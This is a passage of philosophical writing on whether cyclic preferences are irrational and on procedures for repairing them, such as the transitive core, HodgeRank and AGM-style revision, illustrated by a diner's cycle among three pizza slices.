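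Davidson tests this view on a preference cycle. You can rent a large house for $1,000 a month, a medium one for $800 or a small one for $600. You prefer large to medium and medium to small, because $200 is little to pay for the extra space, but you prefer small to large because $400 is too much. Davidson imagines telling you that decision theory counts this as irrational. You reply that those are his standards, not yours. He asks which house you would take if all three were available, and you say the large one. When he objects that you prefer the small one to it, you answer that you do only when the medium one isn't available. Davidson admits that he would have trouble explaining what is wrong with this, and that an argument from sure losses would need questionable assumptions.

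Davidson concludes that he should never have asked anyone to accept decision theory, because everyone already accepts it. An attitude's identity depends partly on how it fits with other attitudes. If someone wanted to stay dry but had no tendency to take an umbrella or stay indoors, we would doubt that they believed it was about to rain. We can attribute beliefs and preferences only to a creature whose attitudes mostly fit together. So any creature that has attitudes has the basic standards of rationality, even if it can't state them.

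It isn't clear that this argument covers transitivity in every case. Davidson includes the principles of decision theory among the shared standards, but he also says that there is no definite list of them and that an agent has to conform only most of the time. If someone's preferences went in circles on every subject, we couldn't say what she wanted. We would probably conclude that we had misunderstood her, since Gozzano (1999), in *Davidson on Rationality and Irrationality*, attributes to Davidson the rule that an apparent breach of logic is more likely to be the interpreter's mistake than the speaker's. But we could still say what she wanted if she had one cycle among three slices of pizza and otherwise preferred more money to less and hot food to cold. Davidson's view therefore allows us to attribute a settled cycle to her.

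It is harder to show that the cycle goes against her own standards. Davidson observed in an earlier essay that if we explain irrationality too well, we turn it into a hidden form of rationality. The diner's concerns explain her cycle completely, because she forms all three preferences by counting concerns, a rule she never breaks. She breaks transitivity, which she follows almost everywhere else, but this may show only that the cycle is unusual for her. Someone who eats meat every day except Friday, for example, departs from his usual practice without going against any of his standards.

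Davidson suggests a way to tell the difference. In his view, holding a principle mainly means thinking in accordance with it, but he considers adding that the person should conform more often when she has more time to think, less emotional stake in the answer, or someone to question her as Socrates would. Savage passes this test, since he gave up his cycle once he looked at the three preferences together. If the diner still has her cycle after a long, calm conversation about pizza, we have little reason to say that it violates one of her own standards.

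### Which preference a requirement would change

Suppose that she does hold transitivity as a standard. Philosophers distinguish two forms that such a requirement can take:

- Wide scope: rationality requires that she not have all three of the preferences A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A.
- Narrow scope: if she has the preferences A ≻ B and B ≻ C, rationality requires her to prefer A to C.

Worsnip explains in *Coherence* that philosophers usually give coherence requirements wide scope, because an agent can remove a clash by giving up any of the attitudes involved. The requirement therefore never determines which one she should give up. It also leaves her more options than the three repairs. For any two slices, she can prefer either one, be indifferent, or have a preferential gap, which makes 64 combinations for the three pairs. A ban on cycles excludes only her own cycle and its reverse, leaving 62.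 Full transitivity permits 29, and transitivity with completeness permits 13.

The narrow form seems more helpful, because it names a particular preference. But in a cycle it applies three times over.

| Preferences she has | What the narrow form requires |
|---|---|
| A ≻ B and B ≻ C | prefer A to C |
| B ≻ C and C ≻ A | prefer B to A |
| C ≻ A and A ≻ B | prefer C to B |

If she obeyed all three demands at once, she would prefer A to C, C to B and B to A, which is her old cycle in reverse. If she obeyed only one, the other two would lapse, because both depend on the preference she would have reversed. Her resulting preferences would therefore depend on which demand she obeyed first.

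Kolodny (2007) argues that scope matters much less for requirements on the attitudes an agent has at one time than for requirements on how she changes them. The diner violates the wide-scope and narrow-scope forms of transitivity at the same moment, and the two forms differ only in which changes count as obeying them. Kolodny thinks some requirements on change have narrow scope, which is a problem for anyone who thinks we have reasons to obey them. If the diner had such a reason, her first two preferences would give her a reason to prefer onion to mushroom, although the onion slice is heavier and costs more. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because an agent could create reasons for one attitude merely by having others.

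### Whether there is a reason to be coherent

Kolodny has argued since 2005 that there is no reason to be coherent as such. Daoust (2023), in *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*, summarises two of his arguments. One is that agents can satisfy every coherence requirement and still be entirely wrong. If the diner ranked the slices alphabetically, her ranking (mushroom, onion, pineapple) would be coherent but have nothing to do with what she cares about. The other is that coherence plays no obvious part in deliberation. When she chooses between onion and mushroom, she thinks about taste, lightness and price, not about whether her preferences are coherent.

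Kolodny also has to explain why incoherence feels wrong to the person who notices it. On his Transparency Account, the feeling of pressure comes from the agent's beliefs about her reasons. Someone who thinks she has conclusive reason to see a dentist, but does not intend to go, feels that she ought to go. She is responding to the reason she thinks she has for going, even though the pressure may look like a demand for consistency. If this is right, the diner will feel pressure to prefer onion to mushroom only if she thinks her reasons favour onion, and she thinks the opposite. Savage could feel the pressure because he took his postulates to be a guide to what he had reason to choose.

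*Kolodny on the normativity of rationality*, a reply to Kolodny, argues that the Transparency Account fails to explain why rationality seems to make demands on us, and sketches a view on which it really does make them. *Are There Reasons to Be Rational?* argues that philosophers who treat reasons as basic should accept that there are reasons to be rational. Many of those who deny that there are such reasons do treat reasons as basic. Even if there is a reason to be rational, we don't know how strong it is, and it need not favour every coherent alternative, such as ranking pizzas alphabetically to avoid the cycle.

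Like Kolodny, the philosophers Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord doubt that coherence is a requirement in its own right. According to *The Normativity of Rationality*, a review of Kiesewetter's book of that name, he also finds it obscure to speak of rational requirements that we may have no reason to follow. But Kiesewetter and Lord think that agents should respond correctly to the reasons they have, and that an agent who does so will be coherent.

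This works well for contradictory beliefs. Nobody can have sufficient evidence both that it is raining and that it isn't, so someone who believes both must hold at least one of the beliefs without sufficient reason. According to Lasonen-Aarnio's *Coherence as Competence* (2021), Kolodny uses this point to distinguish incoherent people from people who are merely mistaken, since he thinks an incoherent person is always in a position to know that one of her attitudes lacks sufficient reason, though not which one. Lasonen-Aarnio objects that people can't always tell what they believe.

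The explanation extends to preference cycles only if an agent's reasons never support all the preferences in a cycle. If a preference is reasonable whenever most of the diner's concerns support it, her reasons form a cycle and she responds to them correctly. But if each slice has a definite overall worth to her, her reasons can't form a cycle and at least one of her preferences is a mistake. So this approach can't show that she is mistaken until we settle the dispute between Baumann and his critics over Fred, who prefers each dish to the one $2 cheaper but prefers the cheapest to the most expensive.

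Daoust lists the four requirements that Kiesewetter examines in detail: to intend what one believes one ought to do, to believe what one thinks the evidence supports, to draw simple logical conclusions, and to intend the necessary means to one's ends. All four concern beliefs and intentions, so transitivity of preference would need its own argument. The premise about reasons is harder to defend for preferences than for beliefs.

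### Preferences that give way under full awareness

According to Alex Worsnip's *What is (in)coherence?*, attitudes are jointly incoherent if it is part of the nature of those attitudes that anyone who has them all tends to give one up when fully aware of them. To be fully aware, the person must consciously know that she has the attitudes, without deceiving herself or keeping them apart in her mind, but she doesn't have to know that they break a rule.

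Suppose a woman says that she intends to tell her friend that the friend's partner is unfaithful, that the only way to tell her is to call today, and that she has no intention of calling. We would think she was joking. If she means it, she doesn't intend to tell her friend, because intending an end includes being disposed either to take the steps one thinks necessary for it or to give it up. People do fail to call in such situations, but usually because they avoid thinking about the intention and the phone call together.

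Worsnip applies the account to preference cycles using the example of a philosopher planning his Saturday. The philosopher prefers working on an article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, because the article matters to him and he can stay in his pyjamas. He prefers volunteering to rewatching a television series, because it would be callous to do otherwise. Yet when he compares only the article and the series, he prefers the series. He can hold all three preferences while he thinks about one pair at a time. If they are incoherent in Worsnip's sense, he will find it hard to keep them all once he considers them together.

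This view comes close to making it true by definition that an incoherent agent would reform. But being disposed to lose a preference isn't a reason to lose it, just as being disposed to yawn when others yawn isn't a reason to yawn. The disposition also doesn't determine which preference the agent will lose. Worsnip leaves open whether anyone has a reason to be coherent. He compares coherence requirements with the rules of Victorian etiquette, which required some things and not others, whether or not anyone had reason to comply.

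The definition can also count in the diner's favour. Suppose she considers her three preferences together and keeps them without difficulty. Then either they are not really preferences, or preference cycles are not incoherent in Worsnip's sense. We can't rule out the second possibility just by insisting that transitivity is a requirement, because Worsnip offers his account as a way to find out which requirements are genuine. The second possibility is more plausible in her case, because her attitudes guide her choices and respond to her concerns, as preferences normally do.

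Daoust argues that people can remain incoherent even when their attitudes are plain to them. He cites experiments in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student who had cared deeply about social justice. They asked participants whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. More than 80% of participants ranked it higher, even when the researchers made them compare the two directly. In later studies, a significant share made the same mistake just after training in probability and statistics.

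Worsnip's condition requires the participants to be aware of their attitudes, not of the clash between them, so it wouldn't help him to reply that they failed to notice the clash. He could also deny that the rules of probability are coherence requirements, but Daoust thinks this would mean that philosophers had been badly wrong about what coherence requires. The experiments concern beliefs, so they don't show that preference cycles would persist in the same way. They do make it risky to assume that full awareness alone would lead the diner to reform her preferences.

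### Incoherence as a reason to look again

On a more modest view, incoherence is a reason to suspend judgement and reassess. Someone who discovers that she believes both that her train leaves at nine and that it leaves at ten should not rely on either belief until she has checked the timetable.

A preference cycle can be evidence of a mistake in the same way. Suppose the diner means to prefer whichever slice is better on most of her three concerns, but gets any given pair the wrong way round one time in ten. Suppose also that every ranking of the slices is equally likely on each concern. Even if she made no mistakes, she would have a cycle in one case out of eighteen. The chance that she has made at least one mistake is 27% before we know whether her preferences form a cycle, and 68% once we learn that they do. Yet each of the three preferences has the same chance of being mistaken, only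 about 25%. With these numbers, the cycle is a good reason for her to check her preferences but a poor reason to drop any particular one.

While she checks, she could treat the three slices as ones she can't yet compare. This is less comfortable than suspending belief, because she still has to eat something. But she can take any slice for now and still refuse to pay a penny for the one she already has, since her preference not to pay for it is not in doubt.

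Checking might also show the diner that she forms her preferences badly. Lasonen-Aarnio proposes that when incoherent people seem irrational, it is because they show bad dispositions, which lead to mistakes in other cases too. Lasonen-Aarnio discusses beliefs and intentions and mostly sets preferences aside, but the idea applies to the diner. If the size of the differences matters to the diner, counting concerns is a bad method, because it ignores how much worse one slice may taste. She then has a reason to change that method, and would have it even if her preferences had never formed a cycle.

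If she finds no mistake of either kind, she has done everything that a reason to reassess requires. A reason to be coherent, however, would remain for as long as the cycle did.

In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents that check their own work. Agolli imagines an agent that examines some software and correctly reasons that it contains a security flaw. A reliable evaluator finds no error but warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The part of the agent that assesses its own reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion. It now believes something it judges to be unjustified, which philosophers call epistemic akrasia.

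Agolli gives an example in which requiring the agent to give up the belief would make the agent worse, though the requirement seems natural. Out of a thousand conclusions that receive such a warning, 900 rest on bad reasoning and 100 on good reasoning. The agent decides what to keep using an internal signal that is present in 95 of the good cases and 45 of the bad ones, so it keeps 140 conclusions. The self-assessment can't use this signal, but its own check classifies 920 of the thousand cases correctly. It rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, and 57 of those 101 rest on good reasoning, so it is wrong in most of the cases where it would overrule the agent.

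Agolli contrasts this with an AI auditor that concludes a company has paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier. Identifiers in that ledger are not unique, so the auditor's self-assessment correctly judges the conclusion unjustified, and the auditor should drop it. Both agents keep a belief that they judge unjustified, but they need opposite corrections, so the conflict alone doesn't show which process erred. Agolli recommends examining the conflict rather than automatically withdrawing the belief. The numbers in the example are invented, and Agolli acknowledges that existing experiments don't establish that any current AI system works this way, but the argument about conflict doesn't depend on that.

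The diner also has two processes that can conflict, comparing slices in pairs and reflecting on all three preferences with transitivity in mind. Even if reflection has served her well in choosing jobs and holidays, that record doesn't show that she should trust it over her pairwise comparisons about pizza. She would need to know which process does better when they conflict. An investigator can check the software for flaws, but the diner can only check her preferences against her concerns. If those concerns support all three preferences, her pairwise comparisons are all correct, even though together they violate transitivity.

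### Wanting to be coherent

She might simply want to be rid of the cycle, much as a smoker might want to stop wanting cigarettes. A preference about one's own preferences is called a second-order preference. Davidson notes that we admire people who judge their own desires and act to change them, and that some have thought this the essence of rationality and the source of freedom. He also finds it odd that the reason for such a change has to come from outside the desire that changes, so that the changed desire itself provides no reason for the change.

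Davidson draws a distinction about belief that helps explain this. Someone can have a reason to be a believer, such as the happiness the belief would bring him, without having any evidence that the belief is true. In the same way, the diner's wish for coherence gives her a reason to become someone who prefers onion to mushroom, but it isn't a reason to prefer onion to mushroom, because it has nothing to do with the slices' taste, weight or price. If she changed and someone asked what she now saw in the onion, she could mention its taste, but she could have said the same before.

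The wish also has no special authority just because it is about her other preferences. Someone else might have the opposite wish. Davidson's father, when accused of inconsistency, would sometimes answer, "I'll contradict myself if I want to." Second-order preferences can also be incoherent. When the diner compared the three repairs before meeting the trader, her preferences among them formed the same cycle as her preferences among the slices. A third-order preference could be used to judge the second-order ones, but the same question would arise about it.

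If she wants to be coherent only because she has read that cyclic preferences are irrational, her wish depends on that claim and should disappear if she comes to reject it. If she dislikes the cycle in itself, as some people dislike an untidy desk, the wish is one more thing she cares about, and it needs no authority over her other preferences because she can weigh it against them.

In the diner's typical year, the onion repair gives her 10 slices that she now likes less than the ones she would otherwise have had. If getting the slice she prefers is worth two cents to her each time, the onion repair costs her 20 cents a year, the mushroom repair 60 cents, and the pineapple repair $1.20. All three would satisfy her wish for coherence equally well. So if being rid of the cycle is worth more than 20 cents a year to her, and changing her preferences has no other drawback, she has a reason by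 her own lights to adopt the onion repair.

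## Procedures for repairing incoherent preferences

A diner who wants to eliminate the cycle in her preferences can choose the repair that changes the fewest of her choices if she knows how often she chooses between each pair of slices. Otherwise, she needs another way to choose a repair. A repair procedure is a rule that turns incoherent preferences into coherent ones. Economists and computer scientists have designed several, mostly to rank products or infer what customers want, but an agent could also apply them to its own preferences.

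### Conditions on a repair

A good procedure should meet at least these conditions:

- Coherence: the result is transitive and contains no cycle.
- No needless change: the procedure keeps every preference that belongs to no cycle, and so leaves coherent preferences as they are.
- Least change: it alters the others as little as possible.
- Neutrality: it doesn't favour an option because of its name. If we swap the names of two options beforehand, the result is the same except for the swap.
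- Approval: the agent would welcome the repair both before and after it.

In *The transitive core*, Nishimura (2018) states versions of the first, second and fourth conditions for an economist who wants to infer someone's true preferences from choices that may include mistakes.

Requiring the diner to approve of a repair after it is made rules out few repairs, because each would make her favour its result. If she must instead approve beforehand, the requirement may rule out too many, because she may rank the repairs themselves in a cycle.

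Least change is hard to define. Suppose the diner drops her preference for mushroom over onion. She still prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, so transitivity requires her to prefer onion to mushroom. She therefore has to either reverse her original preference or drop a second one as well. Whether one reversal is a smaller change than two omissions depends on how we count changes.

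### The symmetry limit

Suppose we know only that the diner prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Now rename the slices, so that A becomes B, B becomes C, and C becomes A. Her preferences become B ≻ C, C ≻ A and A ≻ B, which is the cycle we started with. If a procedure is neutral and doesn't use chance, the renaming must leave its result unchanged too. This leaves three possibilities:

- The result includes A ≽ B. By renaming, it also includes B ≽ C and C ≽ A. Transitivity then gives B ≽ A, so A ~ B, and the same reasoning makes her indifferent between the other pairs.
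- The result includes B ≽ A. By renaming, it also includes C ≽ B and A ≽ C. Transitivity gives A ≽ B, so she is again indifferent between all three.
- The result includes neither, so there is a gap between A and B. By renaming, there are gaps between the other pairs too.

The procedure can therefore return only complete indifference or no ranking, however sophisticated it is. A lottery that gives each repair the same chance is neutral, but the repair it picks still favours one slice, and the diner's preferences give no reason to favour that slice over the others.

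Adding options sometimes breaks the symmetry between possible repairs. Nishimura describes someone who ranks her options in order, except that she prefers the last to the first. If there are at least four options, reversing that preference is the only single reversal that makes her preferences coherent.

But the extra options may have nothing to do with the fault. Suppose we add A-minus, the onion slice less a penny, to the diner's list. The mushroom repair now reverses only her preference for pineapple over mushroom. The onion repair reverses two preferences, for mushroom over A and over A-minus, and the pineapple repair also reverses two. Counting reversals therefore favours the mushroom repair. Adding a pineapple slice less a penny instead would favour the onion repair, and adding a mushroom slice less a penny would favour the pineapple repair, even though her preferences among the three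 original slices are the same in each case.

### Keeping only what no other option disputes

Nishimura's own procedure, the transitive core, returns no ranking for the bare cycle. It keeps X ≽ Y only if no third option conflicts with it. An option Z conflicts with X ≽ Y if the agent has Y ≽ Z and Z ≽ X, at least one of them strictly. Mushroom conflicts with the diner's preference for onion over pineapple, because she prefers pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. The same kind of conflict arises for her other two preferences, so the procedure drops all three.

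It doesn't make her indifferent, because Nishimura requires that the result include X ≽ Y only if the agent's choices already showed it. The diner's choices never showed that she likes pineapple at least as much as onion. The other requirements, besides neutrality and keeping preferences that belong to no cycle, are that:

- reversing all the agent's preferences reverses the result;
- a preference that survives when we consider many options also survives when we consider fewer;
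- a preference that survives alongside every third option, taken one at a time, also survives when we consider them all together.

Nishimura proves that the transitive core is the only procedure that meets all these requirements and always returns a transitive result.

The transitive core works best when the incoherence comes from imperfect perception. Suppose someone likes his coffee sweet but notices only differences of two lumps or more. He is indifferent between two lumps and three, and between three and four, but prefers four to two. The transitive core ranks four above three, because he can tell four lumps from two but can't tell three from two. Nishimura proves that if sweetness varies continuously over a wide enough range, the transitive core recovers the ranking he would have if he could taste every difference.

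The transitive core would also lead the diner to refuse to pay the trader in the Upfront Money Pump. If we include A-minus among her options, her preference for A over A-minus belongs to a longer cycle, A ≻ A-minus ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. But no third option conflicts with that preference, since she prefers both versions of the onion slice to pineapple and prefers mushroom to both versions. The transitive core therefore keeps this preference and drops all the others. Refusing to pay would leave her with one of the three slices at no charge, and she would rank A above A-minus and neither of the other two below it.

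The procedure's drawback is that it discards many preferences. On an ordinary day, the diner would have no preference left to guide her choice between two slices. If someone ranks ten options consistently, except that she prefers the worst to the best, the transitive core drops every preference involving either of those two options. She loses 17 of her 45 preferences, although reversing one would have made them all transitive.

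Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, extend the idea to risky options, such as the gambles in Allais-type choices. They look for the largest part of an agent's preferences that is transitive, satisfies independence and fits with the original preferences.

### Using the strength of the preferences

Suppose the diner also tells us how strong her preferences are. She prefers onion to pineapple by 7, pineapple to mushroom by 2, and mushroom to onion by 3, perhaps measured in the cents she would pay to swap. These strengths break the symmetry, because renaming the slices would attach the 7 to a different pair.

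The simplest procedure gives up the weakest preference, for pineapple over mushroom. The other two preferences then rank mushroom first, onion second and pineapple last (C ≻ A ≻ B). This mushroom repair reverses a preference of strength 2, while the onion and pineapple repairs reverse preferences of strength 3 and 7 respectively.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed another procedure, usually known as HodgeRank, for data such as viewers' ratings of films. It gives each option a score, chosen so that the differences between scores are as close as possible to the strengths of the preferences. For the diner, we need the scores that minimise

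(s(A) − s(B) − 7)² + (s(B) − s(C) − 2)² + (s(C) − s(A) − 3)².

Going round the cycle, the three differences between scores must add up to 0, but the strengths add up to 12. The sum of squares is smallest if we take 4 from each strength, which leaves 3, −2 and −1. The scores with these differences, and an average of zero, are:

- s(A) = (7 − 3)/3 = 4/3
- s(B) = (2 − 7)/3 = −5/3
- s(C) = (3 − 2)/3 = 1/3

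HodgeRank therefore ranks onion first, mushroom second and pineapple third. This reverses two of her preferences, pineapple over mushroom and mushroom over onion, although reversing one would have made her coherent.

| Procedure | Strengths of 7, 2 and 3 | Equal strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the weakest preference | C ≻ A ≻ B | three-way tie |
| HodgeRank | A ≻ C ≻ B | indifference |
| Transitive core | no ranking | no ranking |

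When the strengths are equal, HodgeRank gives one of the two results that symmetry allows, and the transitive core gives the other. When the strengths differ, HodgeRank and the weakest-preference rule give different results because the weakest-preference rule minimises the total strength of the preferences the agent reverses, while HodgeRank minimises the sum of the squared changes to the strengths.

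Jiang and colleagues also consider adding up the changes without squaring them, which makes the result less sensitive to extreme values. In the diner's case, this measure does not rule out any ranking. The changes must total at least 12, and some set of scores reaches exactly 12 for each of the six strict rankings and for complete indifference.

HodgeRank's result also depends on the scale used to measure strength of preference. If the diner preferred onion to pineapple by 3.5 instead of 7, her preferences would have the same order of strength, but the scores would be 1/3 for mushroom, 1/6 for onion and −1/2 for pineapple. Mushroom would then come first, as it does when she gives up her weakest preference.

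The agent that values an apple at both $1 and $2 has a similar problem. Its two prices average $1.50. But at those prices it would trade a dollar for one apple or half an apple, which averages to three quarters of an apple, or about $1.33 per apple. Jiang and colleagues average the logarithms of the exchange rates, which gives a price of about $1.41 whether the rates are in dollars per apple or apples per dollar.

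Jiang and colleagues think that a ranking should come with a "certificate of reliability" based on how much of the data it fails to explain. When the cyclic part of the data is large, they hold, there may be no reasonable overall ranking. The squares of the diner's preference strengths add up to 62. The differences between her scores, squared and added, account for only 14 of this, and the cycle accounts for the other 48, so by this test she should not put much trust in A ≻ C ≻ B. Jiang and colleagues also accept that a cycle need not be an error.

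She also might not approve of either result in advance. In a typical year, she chooses 30 times between pineapple and mushroom and 10 times between onion and mushroom. With the new strengths, the mushroom repair would cost her 60 cents a year and the onion repair 30. She would do better to reverse her preference for mushroom over onion, even though it isn't her weakest.

### Deciding which preferences have priority

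People don't always keep their strongest preferences, since they may put a promise or a principle ahead of a strong taste. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner 2021) describes a procedure for such cases. The procedure is modeled on the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, which concerns how to change one's beliefs after learning something that contradicts them. Sven Ove Hansson and others had already connected changes in preference with changes in belief.

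The procedure starts from a coherent ranking and a new preference that the agent must accept. It also needs an order of priority among the old preferences, or more exactly among those between neighbours in the ranking, since the rest follow from these by transitivity. It then works as follows:

1. Begin with the new preference and add every old one that isn't part of a cycle with it.
2. Take the remaining old preferences in order of priority, and add each one unless it would create a cycle.
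3. If several have the same priority, add all of them or none.

Suppose the diner used to rank onion above pineapple and pineapple above mushroom, but then decides, for her health, that she must prefer mushroom to onion, the heaviest slice. If her preference for onion over pineapple has priority, her new ranking is mushroom, onion, pineapple. If her preference for pineapple over mushroom has priority, her new ranking is pineapple, mushroom, onion. If the two have equal priority, she gives up both and keeps only her preference for mushroom over onion.

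Haret and Wallner require the revised preferences to be coherent and to include the new preference and every old preference that wasn't in conflict. Anything else they include must be an old preference or follow by transitivity. Further conditions require the agent to make the same choices in related cases. For example, suppose the diner ranks a dry cracker below the three slices and then has to accept that she prefers the cracker to onion. Suppose she responds by keeping her preference for onion over pineapple and giving up pineapple over mushroom and mushroom over the cracker. If she also had to keep mushroom over the cracker, only the other two preferences would be in dispute, and she should again keep onion over pineapple.

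Haret and Wallner prove that a procedure meets these conditions exactly when it follows a fixed order of priority. The proof covers only cases where the agent can still keep together any old preferences that it could keep together before accepting further ones. Even then, it guarantees only that the agent is consistent in what it gives up. Haret and Wallner don't try to say which priorities are right.

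The diner with the original pizza cycle has no new preference that she must accept. She holds all three preferences at once, and none has priority over the others. She could treat one as authoritative and put the other two in order, but then she would have chosen which preference to reverse before she applied the procedure.

When Savage revised his Allais-type choices, he gave something like priority to a third, simpler comparison. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that this comparison only added another preference to an inconsistent set. It settled the matter because Savage was more confident about it than about his original choices. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they also see no reason to think it was the only correct solution.

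### Looking for true preferences

Some economists hope to identify which of a person's conflicting preferences is a mistake, so that nobody has to decide which should take priority. To do this, they try to work out what the person would prefer with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification.

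In some cases the mistake is obvious. Energy companies sometimes sell the same product under different, complicated tariffs, and many customers fail to choose the cheapest. It is reasonable to assume that they would rather pay less, as would a diner who pays a penny for the slice she already has.

Other cases are harder to repair. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which some students could sell a coffee mug they had just received, while others could choose between a mug and money. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, yet the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. This difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether the sellers' figure is too high or the choosers' figure is too low.

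Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, imagine a person who chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. If her true preferences are strict and transitive, at least one of these choices must be wrong. To know which one, an economist has to find an error in how she formed that preference. It must be an error by her own standards, since the aim is to help people by their own judgement.

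The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose ignoring choices someone made when her ability to pay attention or process information was impaired. If the diner compared mushroom with onion while talking on the phone, and made her other comparisons carefully, ignoring that comparison would leave A ≻ B ≻ C. But if she made all three carefully, there is nothing to ignore and her cycle remains.

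Infante and colleagues make a deeper objection. They argue that purification assumes each person has an inner rational agent with coherent preferences, which ordinary human psychology distorts, and that nobody has explained how this agent reasons or why its preferences would be coherent. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe chooses cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows exactly how each would affect him, but this may not settle which is better overall. If it doesn't, he can take the more prominent one, as Joe does, without breaking any principle of reasoning.

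Better reasoning may not help the diner either. She already knows how the slices compare on taste, lightness and price, but she lacks a weighting of these concerns that puts the slices in a definite order. Greater intelligence wouldn't supply a weighting if her concerns don't determine one.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification, thinks that correct reasoning can't lead her to cyclic preferences, because the relation "better all things considered" must be transitive. But he doesn't think that sound reasoning always produces a complete ranking. So even if he is right, her true preferences might leave all three slices unranked, as the transitive core does.

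A defender of purification could also drop the inner agent and define the diner's true preferences as those of the coherent person most like her. But in the bare cycle, three coherent people are equally like her, one for each repair. A nutritionist could choose among them by judging the lightest slice best for her, but the diner may not care about lightness more than taste or price.

Infante and colleagues do see a legitimate use for repair procedures. A doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about risk were inconsistent. Under one proposal, the doctor assumes that the patient misweighted some probabilities and adjusts the answers to fit expected utility theory. Infante and colleagues doubt that such answers show any error of reasoning, since people who make Allais-type choices know the probabilities. But they accept that the doctor might adjust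 the answers to reach a decision, as long as nobody pretends that the patient held the adjusted preferences all along. Similarly, a friend who has to order for the diner could use HodgeRank and ask for onion without believing that the diner secretly ranks the slices A ≻ C ≻ B.

### Facts that could settle the repair

A known cause of error gives the diner the best reason to call a repair a correction. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that she normally gets a comparison wrong one time in ten, but that she compared mushroom with onion while on the phone, when she gets comparisons wrong four times in ten. Once she notices the cycle, the chance that this preference is mistaken rises from 40% to 67%, while the chance for each of the others is only 16%, so she has good reason to suspect this one in particular. She would also be correcting it by her own standard, because a mistake here means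 failing to follow her own rule of preferring the slice that is better on most of her concerns. She can check by comparing the two slices again while off the phone.

The strengths of her preferences are also facts about her, but they don't determine which ranking she should adopt. With strengths of 7, 2 and 3, she gets C ≻ A ≻ B if she gives up the weakest preference, A ≻ C ≻ B if she uses HodgeRank, and A ≻ B ≻ C if she wants to lose as little as possible over a typical year. If she does want that, and thinks that small losses on different days add up, she has a reason of her own to choose the onion repair. But the fact that this repair loses her the least doesn't show that her preference for mushroom over onion was wrong.

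An agent's priorities can make a correction well defined if she already has them. A diner who has long cared more about her health than about taste or price can use that priority to decide which preference to keep. A diner who sets priorities only because a procedure requires them is choosing a repair rather than discovering a mistake. She may still have a reason to choose one, such as wanting to remove the cycle from her preferences, but another diner with the same preferences and concerns could choose differently without error.

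## Whether an agent can reason its way to coherence

Suppose the diner wants to get rid of her cycle and has chosen the onion repair because it costs her least over a typical year. She now has to stop preferring mushroom to onion. Decision theorists often assume that she could do this by thinking it over. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote in 1979 that people normally correct intransitive preferences once they notice them, but did not describe how, as Dietrich and colleagues point out in their paper on Savage. The economist Itzhak Gilboa calls a person's behaviour irrational if the person would wish to change it after hearing it analysed, which seems to assume that people who wish to change can do so.

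The philosopher John Broome questioned this assumption in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013). He distinguishes the requirements of rationality, which concern how a person's attitudes fit together, from reasoning, which is a way of acquiring new attitudes. Someone can know exactly what the requirements are and still have no way to reason from her present attitudes to ones that meet them.

### Reasoning with preferences

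In Broome's account, a person who reasons brings some of her attitudes to mind and forms a new one from them, following a rule that seems right to her, even if she can't state it. Reasoning is something she does, unlike the automatic processes that also change people's attitudes. In Broome's example, someone comes to believe that she ought to take a break from work. Often she then intends to take one automatically, but sometimes she has to reason her way to the intention.

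People can reason with preferences as well as beliefs. Dietrich and Staras (2022), in *Reasoning in attitudes*, express such reasoning with the word "rather", a suggestion that Broome credits to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. The diner might think, "Rather onion than pineapple. Rather pineapple than mushroom. So, rather onion than mushroom." These thoughts are about pizza. If she instead thought "I prefer onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, so I prefer onion to mushroom", she would be reasoning about her preferences, and her conclusion would be a belief about herself. That belief would be false if she still preferred mushroom to onion and not the reverse.

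### What reasoning can and cannot achieve

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, formalized this account. A mental state is an attitude to something, such as a preference for onion over pineapple, and all of an agent's mental states at one time make up her constitution, K. A reasoning rule consists of a set of premises P and a conclusion q. The rule adds q to her constitution if she has every attitude in P, and otherwise leaves her constitution unchanged.

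Such rules can add attitudes but not remove them, and their premises can only be attitudes the agent has. Both restrictions come from Broome's view that reasoning is a conscious operation on the contents of one's attitudes. On this view, she can't reason from the absence of a preference, because an absence has no content to bring to mind.

The model distinguishes three kinds of requirement:

| Requirement | Formal condition | Example |
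|---|---|---|
| Closedness: anyone with certain attitudes must also have another | if P ⊆ K, then q ∈ K | if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C |
| Consistency: nobody may have all the attitudes in a forbidden set F | not F ⊆ K | not A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A together |
| Completeness: everyone must have at least one attitude in a set U | K ∩ U is not empty | A ≻ B, B ≻ A or A ~ B |

Transitivity, acyclicity and completeness are three different kinds of requirement on preferences. Dietrich and colleagues prove that reasoning can make preferences transitive but cannot make them acyclic, and that it can make them complete only at the risk of creating new conflicts.

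The proof for closedness gives the agent one rule for each closedness requirement in her theory of rationality. Once she has drawn every inference the rules allow, she satisfies all of these requirements. If her attitudes were consistent to begin with, meaning that some fully rational person could have all of them, perhaps along with others, they still are. That person satisfies the same requirements and so already has every attitude the rules could add.

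The proof for consistency is shorter. Someone who has all the attitudes in a forbidden set will still have them all after reasoning, whatever rules she follows, because reasoning only adds to her attitudes.

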